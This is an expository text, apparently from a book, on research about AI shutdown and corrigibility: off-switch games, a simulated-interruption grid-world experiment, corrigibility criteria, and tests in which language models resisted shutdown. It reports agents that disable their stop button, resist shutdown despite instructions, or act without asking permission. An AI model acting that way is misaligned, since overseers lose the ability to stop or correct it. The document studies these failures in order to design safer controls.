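Even a machine with the right goal may have reasons not to ask. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

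| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the person can't tell whether the code is old or new. The person then does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the person knows that any code they are asked about is new. The average rises to 1.75 points, so the best policy for the two of them has the assistant sometimes act without permission.

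Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. A bystander usually has much less information than a robot's software about what the robot is doing, so the robot's incentive to defer may be weakest on the street.

### An interruption that the robot can't detect

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tried to keep the learning program from detecting that someone had stopped the robot. Pressing a stop button halts the robot's body and puts it under remote control. The software simultaneously replaces the robot's sensor readings with readings from a simulated copy of its surroundings, where the program keeps working and earning reward. The program therefore detects no loss of reward from a halt and has nothing to gain by preventing one.

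The researchers borrowed the idea from adversarial attacks on machine learning. Their button also gives a machine false input, but the maker controls the input, and the machine's body stops even if the deception fails.

They tested the idea in a simple grid world. A simulated robot earned 10 points for each step it spent in one particular square and lost a point for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed the button, after which the robot was moved away from its square. The robot could also go to the button and disable it. Each robot trained for 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps:

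| Condition | Points in a run | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary button during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world, gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world, immediate return | 9,758 | No, but yes in another layout |

The robot with an ordinary button learned to go out of its way to disable it, and scored only 22 points lower than in a run with no interruptions. The robot that people interrupted only after training lost more than 4,000 points but left the button alone, because it had never learned that disabling the button would help.

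The 9,967 points in the virtual-world test include reward for simulated work. The robot's body spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or returning to its square, so the method protects the button but does not recover the work lost during those steps.

The way the robot returned to the real world affected whether it disabled the button. If it regained control immediately, it lost reward while travelling back and could learn to associate that loss with the button. With the button in a different place and no penalty for being elsewhere, the robot disabled it every time. In the gradual version, a non-learning copy of the program drives the body back to work while the original stays in the simulation. With this version, the robot did not disable the button in either layout.

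These results are only a demonstration. A computer can copy a grid world perfectly, but to copy a busy street it would have to simulate every pedestrian well enough that the program detected no difference. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method always works, and they say it offers no guarantee if a machine can inspect and change its own code.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Under the original 2015 definition, a corrigible machine shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, makes sure that any new machine it builds is also corrigible, and otherwise does its job. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm had met all these criteria.

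One early proposal gives the machine a reward for shutting down that exactly replaces what it would have earned by continuing. Carey shows that the machine would still take the button apart if it could earn even slightly more by using the pieces for something else. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that meets all the criteria except the one about new machines, and offers an extension for that. It also notes that the off-switch game starts with a machine that is already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

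In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that several recent language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests, even when explicitly told not to.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such tests show less than many people assume. The tasks involved no serious harm, and in a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad also objects to the theory, arguing that a machine that would rather keep working may still stop when asked, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Similarly, a dog may drop something disgusting when told to, even if it would rather eat it. Expecting resistance even in a catastrophe requires assuming that the machine gives very little weight to what people want.

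Thorstad also warns that some remedies have drawbacks. One recent training method gives a program no preference between a short run and a long one, so it has no reason to prolong its operation. But the program then also passes up harmless chances to do much more useful work by running longer.

Thorstad is right that a few tests can't show how machines would behave in a catastrophe. But the off-switch game and Thorstad's dog example both rely on a machine that interprets a request correctly and gives it enough weight. People need an emergency control for when the machine does neither, or when nobody gave it clear instructions beforehand.

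### Stopping a machine without its cooperation

A power cutoff that the software can't override works whatever the machine has learned or calculated. But it doesn't remove the machine's incentive to stay away from the button. The office robot would still avoid the doorway, and the grid-world robot would still go to the button and disable it if it could.

The all-is-well signal from a wireless handset helps keep a learning robot from evading its stop control. The robot halts beyond the handset's range, so it earns no reward by going there and learns to stay within reach. The designers also have to put the receiver and wiring where the robot can't tamper with them.

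A learning machine can learn to ignore a physical adversarial attack. Suppose a bystander repeatedly stops the office robot with a false stop sign. Each time the robot's program brakes, the trip earns nothing. Occasionally the program tries driving on and earns 10 points. Even Q-learning, which does not learn to avoid halts that people force on it, will learn to drive past the sign, because braking was the program's own action. The proof of safe interruptibility covers commands that override the program, not false information that the program acts on.

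None of these papers tested that case. A robot with a frozen program wouldn't change by itself, though its maker could still repair the weakness. If the robot does learn in service, frequent use of a false sign could also damage its response to real ones. A robot that can't tell the two apart may learn to drive past both, unless its reward penalizes ignoring real signs.
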